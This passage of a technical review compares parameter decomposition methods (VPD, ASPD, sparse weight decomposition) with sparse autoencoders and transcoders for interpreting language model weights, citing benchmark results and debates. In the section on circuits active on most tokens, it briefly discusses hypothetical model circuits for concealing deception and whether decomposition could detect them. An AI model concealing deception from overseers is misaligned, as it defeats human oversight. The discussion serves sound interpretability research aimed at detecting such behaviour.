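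Redundancy is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to remove knowledge from a model. If two mechanisms can each produce the right answer, the importance penalty tends to leave only one in the decomposition and the other in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to do the same copying task in each of its two attention layers, and their method missed many relevant subcomponents. They also found preliminary signs of missing mechanisms in the CSS decomposition, though not in the one for the Python lines. Full decompositions have the same weakness, but it may be worse in targeted ones.

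### Decomposing what fine-tuning changed

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed the weights in a few simple ways, a small number of subcomponents and a small importance network might be enough. The saving would be limited, because each masked run would still have to go through the whole fine-tuned model.

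The pseudonymous blogger bigsnarfdude (2026), in *SVD and VPD*, analysed the fine-tuning changes in a 13-billion-parameter model with singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces. This took 20 minutes without a GPU. At one early layer, the largest piece wrote in almost the same direction as a probe the blogger had already trained on the model's activations (cosine similarity 0.94). However, this method ranks pieces by size, and a large change may have little effect on the model's output.

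bigsnarfdude also ran VPD, though on ten of the fine-tuned model's full matrices rather than on the changes. The run stopped after 11,800 of a planned 50,000 steps because of the compute cost. It had only 128 subcomponents for each matrix, including some that measure 5,120 by 13,696, so most of each matrix probably had to stay in the remainder. The blogger estimates that a decomposition good enough for a paper would need 200,000 steps, about 17 times as many as the run completed, and a larger importance network.

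## Does it work on models with billions of parameters?

The published tests on models of this size cover only one weight matrix per model. In the most detailed test, from September 2026, Cao and colleagues applied VPD and their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), to one matrix in each of three pretrained models. In the two larger models, VPD's subcomponents were close to uninterpretable, while ASPD's were fairly coherent. However, ASPD drops two of the four properties that VPD aims for and closely resembles a transcoder, so its success may support activation-based methods as much as parameter decomposition.

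### VPD on one matrix at a time

Cao and colleagues decomposed the MLP input matrix in the first layer of GPT-2 small. In the two larger models they chose a matrix about halfway through, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The Qwen matrix has 16.8 million weights, about 0.2 per cent of the model. Each run used 2 billion tokens of text and a target L0 of 32. GPT-2's matrix had 24,576 subcomponents and each of the others had 36,864.

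The first test was intruder detection, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and 200 subcomponents per method. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen, where guessing would score 0.20. Many of VPD's subcomponents on Gemma were near-duplicates. For two of them, on average, 44 per cent of the kinds of token that activated either one activated both. This makes intruder detection harder, because the intruder comes from another subcomponent and may look just like the other examples.

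A subcomponent can be active on a recognisable kind of text but have an unrelated effect on its matrix's output. To check this, Cao and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each matrix's output and found the latent that each subcomponent affected most. The judge compared texts that activated the subcomponent with texts that activated the latent, giving 3 points for similar meanings, 2 if it was unsure and 1 for different meanings. They subtracted the average for random pairs, so chance is 0 and the maximum is 2. VPD scored slightly above chance on GPT-2 (0.31) and Qwen (0.17), but not on Gemma (−0.02).

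The last test was editing. The researchers picked an SAE latent as a target and deleted from the weight matrix the subcomponents with the largest estimated effect on that latent. They then measured the target's share of the total change in the SAE's latents, and divided it by the share for randomly chosen subcomponents. VPD's ratios were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, so deleting the selected subcomponents concentrated the change on the target no better than deleting random ones, and on Gemma it did worse.

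The SAEs in the last two tests are trained in nearly the same way as ASPD's sparse code, so these tests favor methods whose parts resemble SAE latents. Intruder detection doesn't depend on an SAE, though, and VPD also did badly on it.

### Was this a fair test of VPD?

Cao and colleagues trained VPD on much less text than was used in the original work. Bushnaq and colleagues used 13 billion tokens to train 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices, while Cao and colleagues used 2 billion to train almost as many for a single GPT-2 matrix. They may also have used too many subcomponents. The GPT-2 matrix has the same shape as an MLP input matrix in the four-layer model, but they gave it more than twice as many subcomponents as remained alive in that entire model. This is probably well beyond the recommended limit of about twice the number needed. However, in one run on the four-layer model, using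 four times the usual number caused no obvious harm.

Another concern is that Cao and colleagues used the same importance weight and learning rates for all three models, though these settings usually need tuning for each new model. Their importance weight was 0.00001, a twentieth of the value in the published run. A lower weight makes sense for a single matrix, because damage to one matrix affects the model's predictions less than damage to 24. But the best value is unlikely to be the same for GPT-2 and Qwen.

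Cao and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the runs with an importance weight that was adjusted automatically during training to bring L0 close to its target. VPD scored 0.34 on GPT-2 and 0.20 on Qwen in intruder detection, slightly lower than before, so a badly chosen importance weight doesn't by itself explain the failure. They didn't change the learning rates.

They also tried ignoring causal importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues did. This raised VPD's score on GPT-2 from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as a transcoder's 0.54 on that matrix. VPD still scored only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. So VPD's poor result on GPT-2 came largely from counting weak activity, but its results on the larger models did not.

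Decomposing one matrix may be unusually hard for VPD, which learns mainly from changes in the model's final predictions. Changing one attention matrix in a model as deep as Qwen-3-8B may barely affect its output, so many subcomponents could look unneeded even if they have a definite function inside the model. Cao and colleagues make the related argument that the learning signal has to pass through every later layer before it reaches the matrix.

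Cao and colleagues tested this by adding a loss for errors in the matrix's own output. With the 0.1 cut-off, the new loss raised VPD's intruder score from 0.22 to 0.38 on Gemma and from 0.26 to 0.34 on Qwen, but lowered it on GPT-2. They still regard these subcomponents as uninterpretable, although 0.38 is well above chance and higher than the transcoder's 0.29 on the same Gemma matrix. A weak learning signal therefore seems to be part of VPD's problem on larger models.

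The comparison also omits a basic check by reporting no CE degradation or KL divergence for any method, so we can't tell whether the VPD runs had converged. A decomposition that makes no sense would be a serious problem for VPD if it reproduced the model well, but if it was undertrained, it would mainly show that VPD needs more compute or tuning.

These results show that VPD can fail when applied with little tuning to single matrices of larger models, but they don't show that a well-tuned run on a whole model would fail. Bushnaq and colleagues had written five months earlier that scaling would probably reveal unforeseen problems and require further improvements.

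### How ASPD works

ASPD gives each subcomponent a matching feature in the model's activations. In principle, one could train for this match directly by removing each subcomponent, measuring its effect on every feature and penalising subcomponents that affect many of them. With 36,864 of each, this would mean checking about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids this by using the same sparse code for features and subcomponents.

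An encoder reads the residual stream r and produces a code z with about 32 nonzero entries per token. A decoder D uses the code to rebuild the residual stream, as in an SAE:

r̂ = D z

The same code determines which subcomponents are active. If entry c is positive, subcomponent c is fully on, and otherwise it is off. The active subcomponents then rebuild the output of the weight matrix from its input x:

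ŷ = Σ (V · x) U, summed over the active subcomponents

Suppose the code's entries for subcomponents A and B from the earlier 2-by-2 example are 0.7 and 0. For the input (1, 1), A contributes 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4), and B contributes nothing. The 0.7 affects how the decoder rebuilds the residual stream, but A's contribution would be the same if the entry were 0.1.

Training lowers the sum of two errors:

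loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

Here y is the matrix's true output, and in practice each error is divided by the variance of what it measures. A small third term reactivates entries of the code that are no longer used. ASPD doesn't need a penalty on importance because its encoder keeps only the largest entries, and it doesn't have to run the later layers because it measures both errors inside the model.

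The encoder usually reads the residual stream just before the matrix acts. For attention output matrices like the one in Qwen, it reads the stream just after attention has written to it, so the code depends partly on the output it is meant to help rebuild. This is acceptable for describing what the matrix did, but the subcomponents can't replace the matrix in a running model, because choosing the active ones requires the original matrix's output.

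### How close is ASPD to a transcoder?

Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. Suppose the encoder reads the matrix's input x instead of the residual stream, and each subcomponent's read vector V is also its row in the encoder. If we ignore biases and the limit on active entries, the subcomponent is on when V · x is positive, so it contributes

(V · x) U if V · x is positive, and 0 otherwise.

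This is ReLU(V · x) U, which is what a transcoder latent contributes. Without the residual stream error, the training goal is also the same as a transcoder's. Cao and colleagues call this version a PD Transcoder. It replaces one matrix, while an ordinary transcoder replaces a whole MLP.

The argument also applies to an SAE trained on the matrix's output. Suppose one of its latents measures the output y along a direction e. Since y = Wx, the latent's value before the nonlinearity is e · Wx = (Wᵀe) · x. Its read vector is therefore Wᵀe, and its write vector is its decoder column. If a parameter decomposition only has to describe what each part reads, when it is active and what it writes, this SAE is also a parameter decomposition.

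The table compares the three methods. Each edit targets a single SAE latent, and a score of 1 means doing no better than deleting random subcomponents.

| Test and model | VPD | PD Transcoder | ASPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection, GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Intruder detection, Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Intruder detection, Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Matching meanings, GPT-2 small | 0.31 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
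| Matching meanings, Gemma 2 2B | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Matching meanings, Qwen-3-8B | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Edits, GPT-2 small | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Edits, Gemma 2 2B | 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Edits, Qwen-3-8B | 0.9 | 2.5 | 6.7 |

On Qwen, the largest model, the transcoder scores slightly higher than ASPD on intruder detection and matching meanings, but the differences are within the margin of error. ASPD clearly leads in intruder detection on the other two models. Cao and colleagues attribute the transcoder's poor score on Gemma to its input, which comes from activations inside the MLP. They suspect these contain less information than the residual stream, and most of the transcoder's latents were active on only a few unrelated tokens. On Gemma, ASPD thus seems to benefit from finding its features in the residual stream, where researchers often train SAEs.

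ASPD's editing ratio of 6.7 on Qwen overstates its advantage over the transcoder. Deleting the chosen ASPD subcomponents put about 5.3 per cent of the total change on the target latent, compared with 5.0 per cent for the transcoder, so both methods hit the target about equally well and about 95 per cent of the change fell on other latents. The ratios differ much more because random ASPD edits put only about 0.8 per cent of the change on the target, while random transcoder edits put about 2 per cent there. The pattern was similar when the edits targeted sets of up to 50 latents. ASPD's ratio on Qwen was then 11.1 and the transcoder's 2.0, but the shares of the change that fell on the targets were 4.4 and 3.9 per cent.

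### What explains the gap between VPD and the other methods?

ASPD and the PD Transcoder omit VPD's ablation losses, which train the model's output to change little when unneeded parts are removed. To test whether this matters, Cao and colleagues added a random version of these losses to the transcoder. This version switched about half of the inactive latents fully on at each step. The transcoder's intruder score fell from 0.54 to 0.18 on GPT-2, from 0.29 to 0.24 on Gemma and from 0.60 to 0.22 on Qwen. A loss that encouraged the transcoder's parts to sum to the weights did less harm, lowering the Qwen score to 0.36. On GPT-2, the same loss improved the score for matching meanings from 0.94 to 1.14.

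Removing the ablation losses from VPD did not close the gap. A version without these losses, which learned from errors in the matrix's own output, scored 0.28, 0.30 and 0.27 on the three models. Its score on Qwen was less than half the transcoder's, although both methods had similar training goals.

Some of the gap must therefore come from other differences. VPD predicts importances with a transformer, makes them sparse with a penalty, and trains at a lower learning rate. ASPD and the transcoder select a fixed average number of parts, revive unused ones and use Matryoshka training. Researchers developed these techniques for SAEs over several years. Combining VPD's losses with a better way of selecting the active subcomponents would be a useful next experiment.

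### What ASPD gives up

ASPD only requires the selected subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output. The subcomponents don't have to add up to the original weights, and switching on the inactive ones may change the output. For example, ASPD would allow the earlier matrix that leaves a plane unchanged to be split into four subcomponents, one for each input direction, even though they add up to twice the original matrix.

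Editing the weights with such a decomposition can damage the outputs for other inputs. If we delete the specialist that reads and writes (1, 0), the matrix turns the input (1, 0) into zero, as intended. But it also turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), even though this specialist was off for that input. An ablation loss is meant to prevent such side effects.

In the editing test, Cao and colleagues measured changes only at tokens where a target latent was active. Their scores cover unwanted effects on other latents at those tokens, but not damage to other text. The results therefore don't show that ASPD's edits are safe in the sense that VPD's training is supposed to ensure.

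An experiment by Vigouroux and Sharkey shows that a decomposition can reconstruct a model's output well and still be flawed. They decomposed a 12-layer model using only the two Python import lines from their editing study, without general text or the remainder that normally accompanies it. The subcomponents reproduced the model's output on those lines, but removing any of them had heavy side effects on other text. ASPD should be less vulnerable because it trains on general text, but it has no other protection.

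Cao and colleagues acknowledge that VPD's ablation losses could make parts easier to edit independently and prevent feature splitting. They doubt whether fully independent parts are achievable, and leave adapting these losses to ASPD for future work. For now, ASPD offers better interpretability on larger models but lacks the main safeguards that distinguish VPD from a transcoder.

### Decomposing all of GPT-2 small

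Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, using 2 billion tokens and four GPUs. Each matrix had 6,144 subcomponents, or 442,368 in total, and the average token used 32 per matrix, or 2,304 in total. The subcomponents contain about a billion numbers, 12 times as many as the 85 million weights they describe. By comparison, VPD's living subcomponents for the four-layer model contain roughly as many numbers as the model has weights, and each token used eight or nine per matrix on average.

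They used the decomposition to study how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads in later layers use this to steer attention away from "John", and name-mover heads then copy the other name to the output.

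ASPD found subcomponents that match several of these steps. In one induction head, a query subcomponent is active on names and a key subcomponent on tokens that follow a name. Together they make the second "John" attend to "went", the token after the first "John". Deleting the pair from GPT-2's weights removed this attention pattern. In an S-inhibition head, a query subcomponent active on prepositions works with a key subcomponent active on names, especially repeated ones. Deleting that pair greatly reduced attention from the final "to" to the second "John".

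To find connections between heads, the researchers measured how closely one subcomponent's write vector aligns with another's read vector, and how strongly the first contributes when the second is active. Subcomponents for repeated names and for induction were among the strongest inputs to the S-inhibition head. This agrees with the known circuit and adds detail about the weights that connect its heads.

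This is useful evidence that ASPD can describe attention, which SAEs and transcoders leave partly unexplained. But the researchers used an existing map of the circuit to decide where to look, so the study doesn't show that they would have found the circuit without it. They studied one prompt, and they measured how the deletions changed attention patterns rather than GPT-2's choice of name. The query, key and value matrices of each layer also share one sparse code, so some agreement between the meanings of their subcomponents is built in.

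The explanation is also less specific than the behaviour. In the name-mover head they examined, Cao and colleagues found a subcomponent for female words that promotes female names and suppresses male ones, but found none for "Mary". The female-word subcomponent could explain why GPT-2 chooses Mary over John, but not how it would choose between Mary and Anna. They suggest that more subcomponents per matrix might reveal finer distinctions. However, several subcomponents already seem to mean "token after a name", and they acknowledge this could be feature splitting.

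### Sparse weight decomposition

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a larger model with a method that requires much less training. The method approximates a matrix W as the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one part that uses only some of the inputs and affects only some of the outputs.

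In GPT-2 small, for example, an MLP output matrix W maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so an ordinary rank-one part of it has 3,840 numbers. Yan and colleagues used 768 parts and, in their main version, allowed A and B together half as many nonzero entries as W has, or an average of 1,536 per part.

This is a different kind of sparsity from VPD's. Each part has fewer connections, but the method doesn't limit how many parts the model uses to process an input, and in the full replacement every part is active on every token. The method also produces no more parts than the matrix's smaller dimension, so it can't give every feature in superposition its own part.

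The method's main advantage is that it needs very little data. For one GPT-2 matrix, 16,384 tokens were enough to keep the rise in loss below 0.001, while a transcoder needed about 2 million tokens to do as well. For one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens were enough to leave the loss essentially unchanged.

Keeping the rise in loss small is easier when the rest of the model is intact, and this also affects the study's circuit results. Yan and colleagues kept only the most influential parts of a matrix, fixed the others at their average values, and measured how much of the model's performance on a task remained. One version, which decomposed the matrix without using any data, preserved 96 per cent of GPT-2's score on completing Python documentation with 3 of the 768 parts. This may be mainly because the task hardly depends on the matrix.

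Sparse weight decomposition usually needed fewer connections than transcoders to preserve a behaviour. On a task of choosing a later year, its sparser version needed 12,303 connections, while a transcoder needed 48 latents with a total of 184,320 connections. But this measure favours a method designed to have few connections. The results were more mixed when the researchers replaced a whole MLP, and the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons that counted parts rather than connections.

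Errors also accumulated when Yan and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's attention and MLP matrices. The loss was 3.90, and they had to train the nonzero entries further to reduce it to 3.44. This training optimized next-token prediction, with no term to keep the result close to GPT-2's own weights. The evidence on interpretability is also thin. A language model labelled six selected parts from the year task, and four of the labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements.

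The study includes a second outside test of VPD, on one MLP output matrix of GPT-2 small. A version of VPD trained on the model's final predictions never got close enough to the original model's loss for a fair circuit comparison, even after 1.6 billion tokens. A version trained on the matrix's own output got close enough with 4.2 million tokens. This supports the idea that final predictions are a poor training signal for a single matrix.

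However, this VPD baseline differs even more from the original. The description of its training includes no random or adversarial masks, and the baseline apparently uses the predicted importances directly as masks. Bushnaq and colleagues report that training on such masks easily gives almost perfect reconstruction, so the failure may come from the settings. In the second version, the importance network for Qwen3.5-27B also had a hidden layer of only 12 units to predict the importance of 12,288 subcomponents, while the original VPD used an eight-layer transformer with a width of 2,048.

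Applying VPD to every matrix of GPT-2 small would be a better test, since the method could then learn from the combined effect of all its subcomponents. Neither study reports scores for such a run.

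## What do proponents and sceptics take the evidence to show?

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues wrote in their May 2026 linkpost for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". They are more cautious in the paper, where they call their model small and expect unforeseen problems with larger ones. They also say that key parts of VPD may need rethinking, though they think its successors will resemble it in spirit.

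These statements are consistent if "ready" means that VPD is worth trying on larger models, not that it will work on them. The evidence so far supports only the claim that it is worth trying, since Cao and colleagues found VPD's subcomponents close to uninterpretable on single matrices of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B. The proponents' confidence rests more on an argument about what kind of explanation researchers can get from the weights than on results at scale.

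### The case for the weights

The basic idea, as Christensen and Smith put it, is that if gradient descent writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. Goodfire likens activations to a model's thoughts and argues that reading them doesn't explain the computations that produced them.

In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Lee Sharkey gave the example of a network that recognises cats and whose activations on cat pictures fall into groups by the cat's posture. Someone studying the activations could find and name these groups. But the network may process every cat the same way from there on, in which case posture plays no part in its computation and the groups only describe the pictures. Sharkey therefore wants to identify the computations first and work out from them which variables the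 network uses.

The VPD paper's main argument is that a transcoder can compute things that the MLP it replaces can't, because it is a new, much wider network, often with a different nonlinear function. To be sure that it works the way the MLP does, researchers would need to know roughly what form the MLP's computation takes and design the transcoder to match. By contrast, any combination of VPD's subcomponents, under any masks, is a matrix of the same shape as the original, so the original network could have had those weights. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as letting the network itself reveal the form of its computation.

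Users of transcoders accept part of this criticism. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), Chris Olah of Anthropic, a company that uses transcoders to trace circuits, also warns that an interpretable tool may predict a network's output accurately without using the network's mechanism.

However, an explanation can stay within the architecture and still be wrong. The made-up expert networks described earlier, one for each training text, also consist of weights that the original network could have had. VPD needs its ablation tests to rule them out, so the argument depends on the decomposition's robustness, which is incomplete.

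Requiring the parts to sum to the weights is also a weak constraint by itself, as Guy Dar notes in the blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*. In the four-layer model, 10,000 subcomponents contain far more numbers than an MLP matrix has entries to match. Dar adds that sparsity and low rank may make the constraint more effective.

Dar also points out that faithfulness depends on how one writes the network down. In Llama models, each MLP neuron reads the input x with two vectors, u and v, and writes along a third, p:

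output = σ(u · x) × (u · x) × (v · x) × p

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the first factor works like a gate. Without the gates, the neurons would add up to a simpler network called a bilinear MLP. The Llama MLP is a sum of simple parts, each multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the input, which is the form an SPD decomposition of the bilinear MLP would take. So an ordinary MLP already counts as a faithful decomposition of a bilinear MLP, although nobody trained it for that purpose. VPD may well assume less than a transcoder does, but researchers still choose both to split matrices and to make the parts rank-one.

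### Would an SAE have done as well?

If subcomponents are pieces of the weights, they should make it easier to change a model in predictable ways. In June 2026, Bushnaq tested this in the German experiment described earlier, which aimed to remove German and keep everything else. By mistake, training protected only English text, and the error turned out to be informative.

The first version of the edit adjusted the strengths of 16 subcomponents. Like the LoRAs, it often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian, as one might expect from the instructions. Bushnaq then read the labels of the 16 subcomponents and found that most concerned foreign languages in general. Adjusting only the one with a purely German label left French and Spanish almost untouched but still damaged Italian, and a closer look suggested that this subcomponent wasn't purely German after all. A LoRA confined to the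 same weight matrix also damaged the other languages, so knowing which matrix to edit was not enough.

A commenter on *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, the post about this experiment, asked whether an SAE would have done as well, since its training data would also have included plenty of German and its latents would have been labelled. Bushnaq replied that it was unclear what the equivalent edit would be. A rank-one change to the weights needs a read direction and a write direction, and an SAE latent would specify only one of them. Subtracting a "German" direction from the activations could steer the model instead, but a constant subtraction would also disturb the model's processing of text that contains no German.

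That last problem seems avoidable. An SAE latent is active only at some tokens, so one could subtract its direction only there, though this would require running the SAE alongside the model. The experiment is good evidence that a subcomponent's label can help to predict and correct side effects, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question, because Bushnaq did not run a comparison with SAEs.

### Circuits that are active on most tokens

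The LessWrong post *making sense of parameter space decomposition* argues that it is plausible to assume a language model needs only a few mechanisms for each input, because tasks like forecasting the weather and translating Ancient Greek should have little in common.

A commenter under the VPD announcement doubted that the circuits that matter most are rarely used, as the method assumes. Circuits for concealing deception, or for steering a story towards some goal, might be active at one token in 10,000 during pretraining. If the model came to rely on them in later training, they could be active far more often, and a method that looks for rarely used parts might miss them.

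In the reply mentioned earlier, Bushnaq and colleagues conceded that VPD would struggle to separate circuits that are all active everywhere, but noted that it had found the previous-token pair even though the model uses both parts almost constantly. They added that if circuits are sometimes inactive, separating them should lower the training loss, unless they always switch on and off together.

A small calculation supports this reply and shows its limits. Suppose a matrix contains two circuits with different read and write vectors, and the model needs each at 90 per cent of tokens, independently of the other. If VPD separates them correctly, the model needs an average of 1.8 subcomponents per token. If each subcomponent instead mixes the two circuits, the model needs both subcomponents whenever it needs either circuit, which is at 99 per cent of tokens. The average is then 1.98.

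Separating the circuits therefore lowers the count by 9 per cent. The reduction would be 47 per cent if the model needed each circuit on 10 per cent of tokens, but only 0.1 per cent if it needed each on 99.9 per cent. There is still an incentive to separate frequently needed circuits, but it can become negligible next to the other terms of the loss.

The previous-token example is inconclusive. It involves one dominant subcomponent in each of two matrices, so VPD didn't have to separate either from an equally active one. The model was also trained only to predict text, so the example can't show what happens to a circuit that is used more after later training.

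SAEs also depend on sparsity, so this objection doesn't favour them. The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's interview suggest that parameter decomposition may do better on deception. Deceptive behaviour might appear in many activation directions, which would be hard for an SAE to capture as one concept, but a single mechanism in the weights might produce them all. VPD's published case studies concern pronouns, brackets, emoticons and languages, so they don't test either this suggestion or the objection.

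### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

An older dispute concerns the requirement that the parts sum to the original weights. In June 2025, a commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing SPD argued that this requirement defeats the method. The commenter reasoned that under superposition, a network uses the same weights for several computations at once, so the parts for those computations should add up to more than the weights.

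In the earlier example of a matrix that leaves a plane unchanged, the commenter would keep a separate part for each feature, even though those parts add up to twice the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues would require the parts to add up to the matrix itself and would describe it as a single operation, because the network does the same thing to every feature.

They expect a matrix to split up only where the network does different things with different features. In their theory of how circuits share a network, the circuits' weights add up exactly to the network's weights, and they said they could not find a general theory in which this fails. They also argue that a network can't contain more circuits than weights, even in superposition. That limit is high, since a single MLP matrix in the four-layer model has millions of weights.

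The two sides also disagreed about SPD's result on the 50-neuron toy network, where it split the MLP input matrix by function but left the output matrix whole. The commenter thought SPD should have split both, and predicted problems in transformers. An MLP's output matrix writes to the residual stream, which leads directly to the predictions, so there may be no later nonlinear function to remove interference between parts.

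Bushnaq and colleagues replied that leaving an output matrix whole was probably correct, because splitting it into a separate part for each circuit would be very noisy. Their theory had assumed the opposite until Linda Linsefors, who later co-authored the VPD paper, found the mistake.

The language model results don't fit either expectation neatly. VPD found the six emoticon subcomponents in an MLP output matrix, so it can find specialised parts there, and the model doesn't seem to use that matrix only as a single operation. But VPD found fewer parts overall than superposition might suggest. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of up to 768, which allows 18,432 independent directions in total, and VPD kept only 9,972 subcomponents alive. Some individual matrices may still have more parts than their rank.

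Whether mechanisms sum to the network's weights is an empirical question, but it's hard to test. Both sides agreed that the 50-neuron network was a poor test because of the flaw described earlier. VPD's imperfect reconstruction could mean that real mechanisms add up only approximately, or that training hasn't found the right parts. A better test would use a network known to run many overlapping circuits, so researchers could check whether the circuits' weights sum to the network's weights.

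If the mechanisms don't sum to the original weights, a weaker requirement might be enough, namely that removing any set of mechanisms corresponds to some setting of those weights. But each combination of mechanisms would then need its own setting. Ten mechanisms have 1,024 combinations, whereas if the mechanisms do sum to the original weights, ten sets of weights are enough to build them all.

### A short list of parts can hide a complicated computation

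Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear functions. A short list of active subcomponents describes the weights that matter at a token, so it is only a proxy for that description, as are the subcomponents' low rank and rare use.

The proxy can fail when subcomponents feed the same neuron. Suppose one subcomponent contributes 2 and another contributes b. If they feed separate neurons, the first neuron outputs ReLU(2) = 2 whatever b is. If they feed the same neuron, it outputs ReLU(2 + b), which is 0 when b is −3 and 5 when b is 3. The list has two subcomponents in both cases, but when they share a neuron, we can't say what the first does without knowing about the other. If 50 subcomponents fed the same neuron, there would be 1,225 pairs to consider, as well as larger combinations.

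Bushnaq and colleagues took a preliminary look at such interactions in their model's MLPs and found signs that the interactions were simpler than in the worst case. They suspect that training encourages this, because it would be hard to remove many parts freely if they all interacted. They consider the result encouraging but far from definitive.

The same gap affects their attribution graphs. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), with a = 2 and b = 0, so its output is 1. The gradient with respect to a is 1, so a's attribution (activation times gradient) is 2. But removing a would lower the output by only 1, to 0. We also can't tell from the attribution that the output would be 0 if a were 0.5.

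Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could compute the model's output from an attribution graph without the model itself. They call their present explanations incomplete for this reason and aim for a computational graph, which would include the function that connects each part to the next. Their attribution graphs also rely on gradients, and so share the weakness that led SPD to stop using gradients to score parts.

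They defend the graphs as a useful basic picture of how information flows, similar to those other researchers build from cross-layer transcoders. That seems fair, but it gives VPD a smaller advantage than the argument for studying weights suggests. Studying weights was meant to explain computations, and the published explanations of MLPs still mostly show what influences what. VPD does better on attention scores, because the sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents is the actual calculation.

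A third group of researchers questions whether tracing circuits requires a learned decomposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. A neuron's function is also known exactly, since it is a weighted sum followed by a fixed nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues mention similar work but maintain that a network's computations may not correspond to its neurons. Neurons also provide no way to divide the attention matrices.

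### Which disagreements can experiments settle?

Experiments could test several of these disputes, though they would be difficult to run. Researchers could plant two circuits in a network, vary how often both are active and see when VPD stops separating them. They could also repeat the German edit with an SAE, or measure how strongly subcomponents interact in a larger model. A well-tuned decomposition of a whole model with billions of parameters would support the readiness claim, and repeated failures to produce one would count against it.

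Other disputes depend on what people want from an explanation, and interference is the clearest case. When two layers have features in superposition, some of the weights connecting those features are by-products of the overlap. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls these interference weights "real", since they connect features in the model, but also a big problem for describing its circuits. Experiments can measure what a connection does, but they can't settle how to define interference. One definition compares the model's weights with the "real" ones behind them. A 2026 follow-up in Transformer Circuits Thread instead counts a connection as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

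Bushnaq and colleagues face the same choice when an adversary exploits noise from unused circuits. They grant that those circuits are slightly involved in the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They usually think a much shorter description is worth that loss. They also suggest that a future version of VPD could offer descriptions at several levels of detail, from a few important parts to nearly everything the model uses, so that users could choose for themselves.

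People also disagree about whether a correct decomposition exists. The show notes for Sharkey's interview say that none is objectively right, because each divides a continuous object into discrete pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues refer to "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that one must first accept that these exist outside toy networks. Repeated runs find different parts, which should trouble people who accept this but may not trouble those who only want a useful description.

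The disagreement about whether to attempt full reverse engineering is partly about goals and partly about what it will achieve. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to explain whole models, and eventually to design networks with more of the qualities people want. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards work with measurable or nearer-term benefits. A more faithful decomposition would persuade them to move back only if it also helped with something they need to do, such as finding the cause of a dangerous behaviour, sooner or more reliably than simpler tools can.
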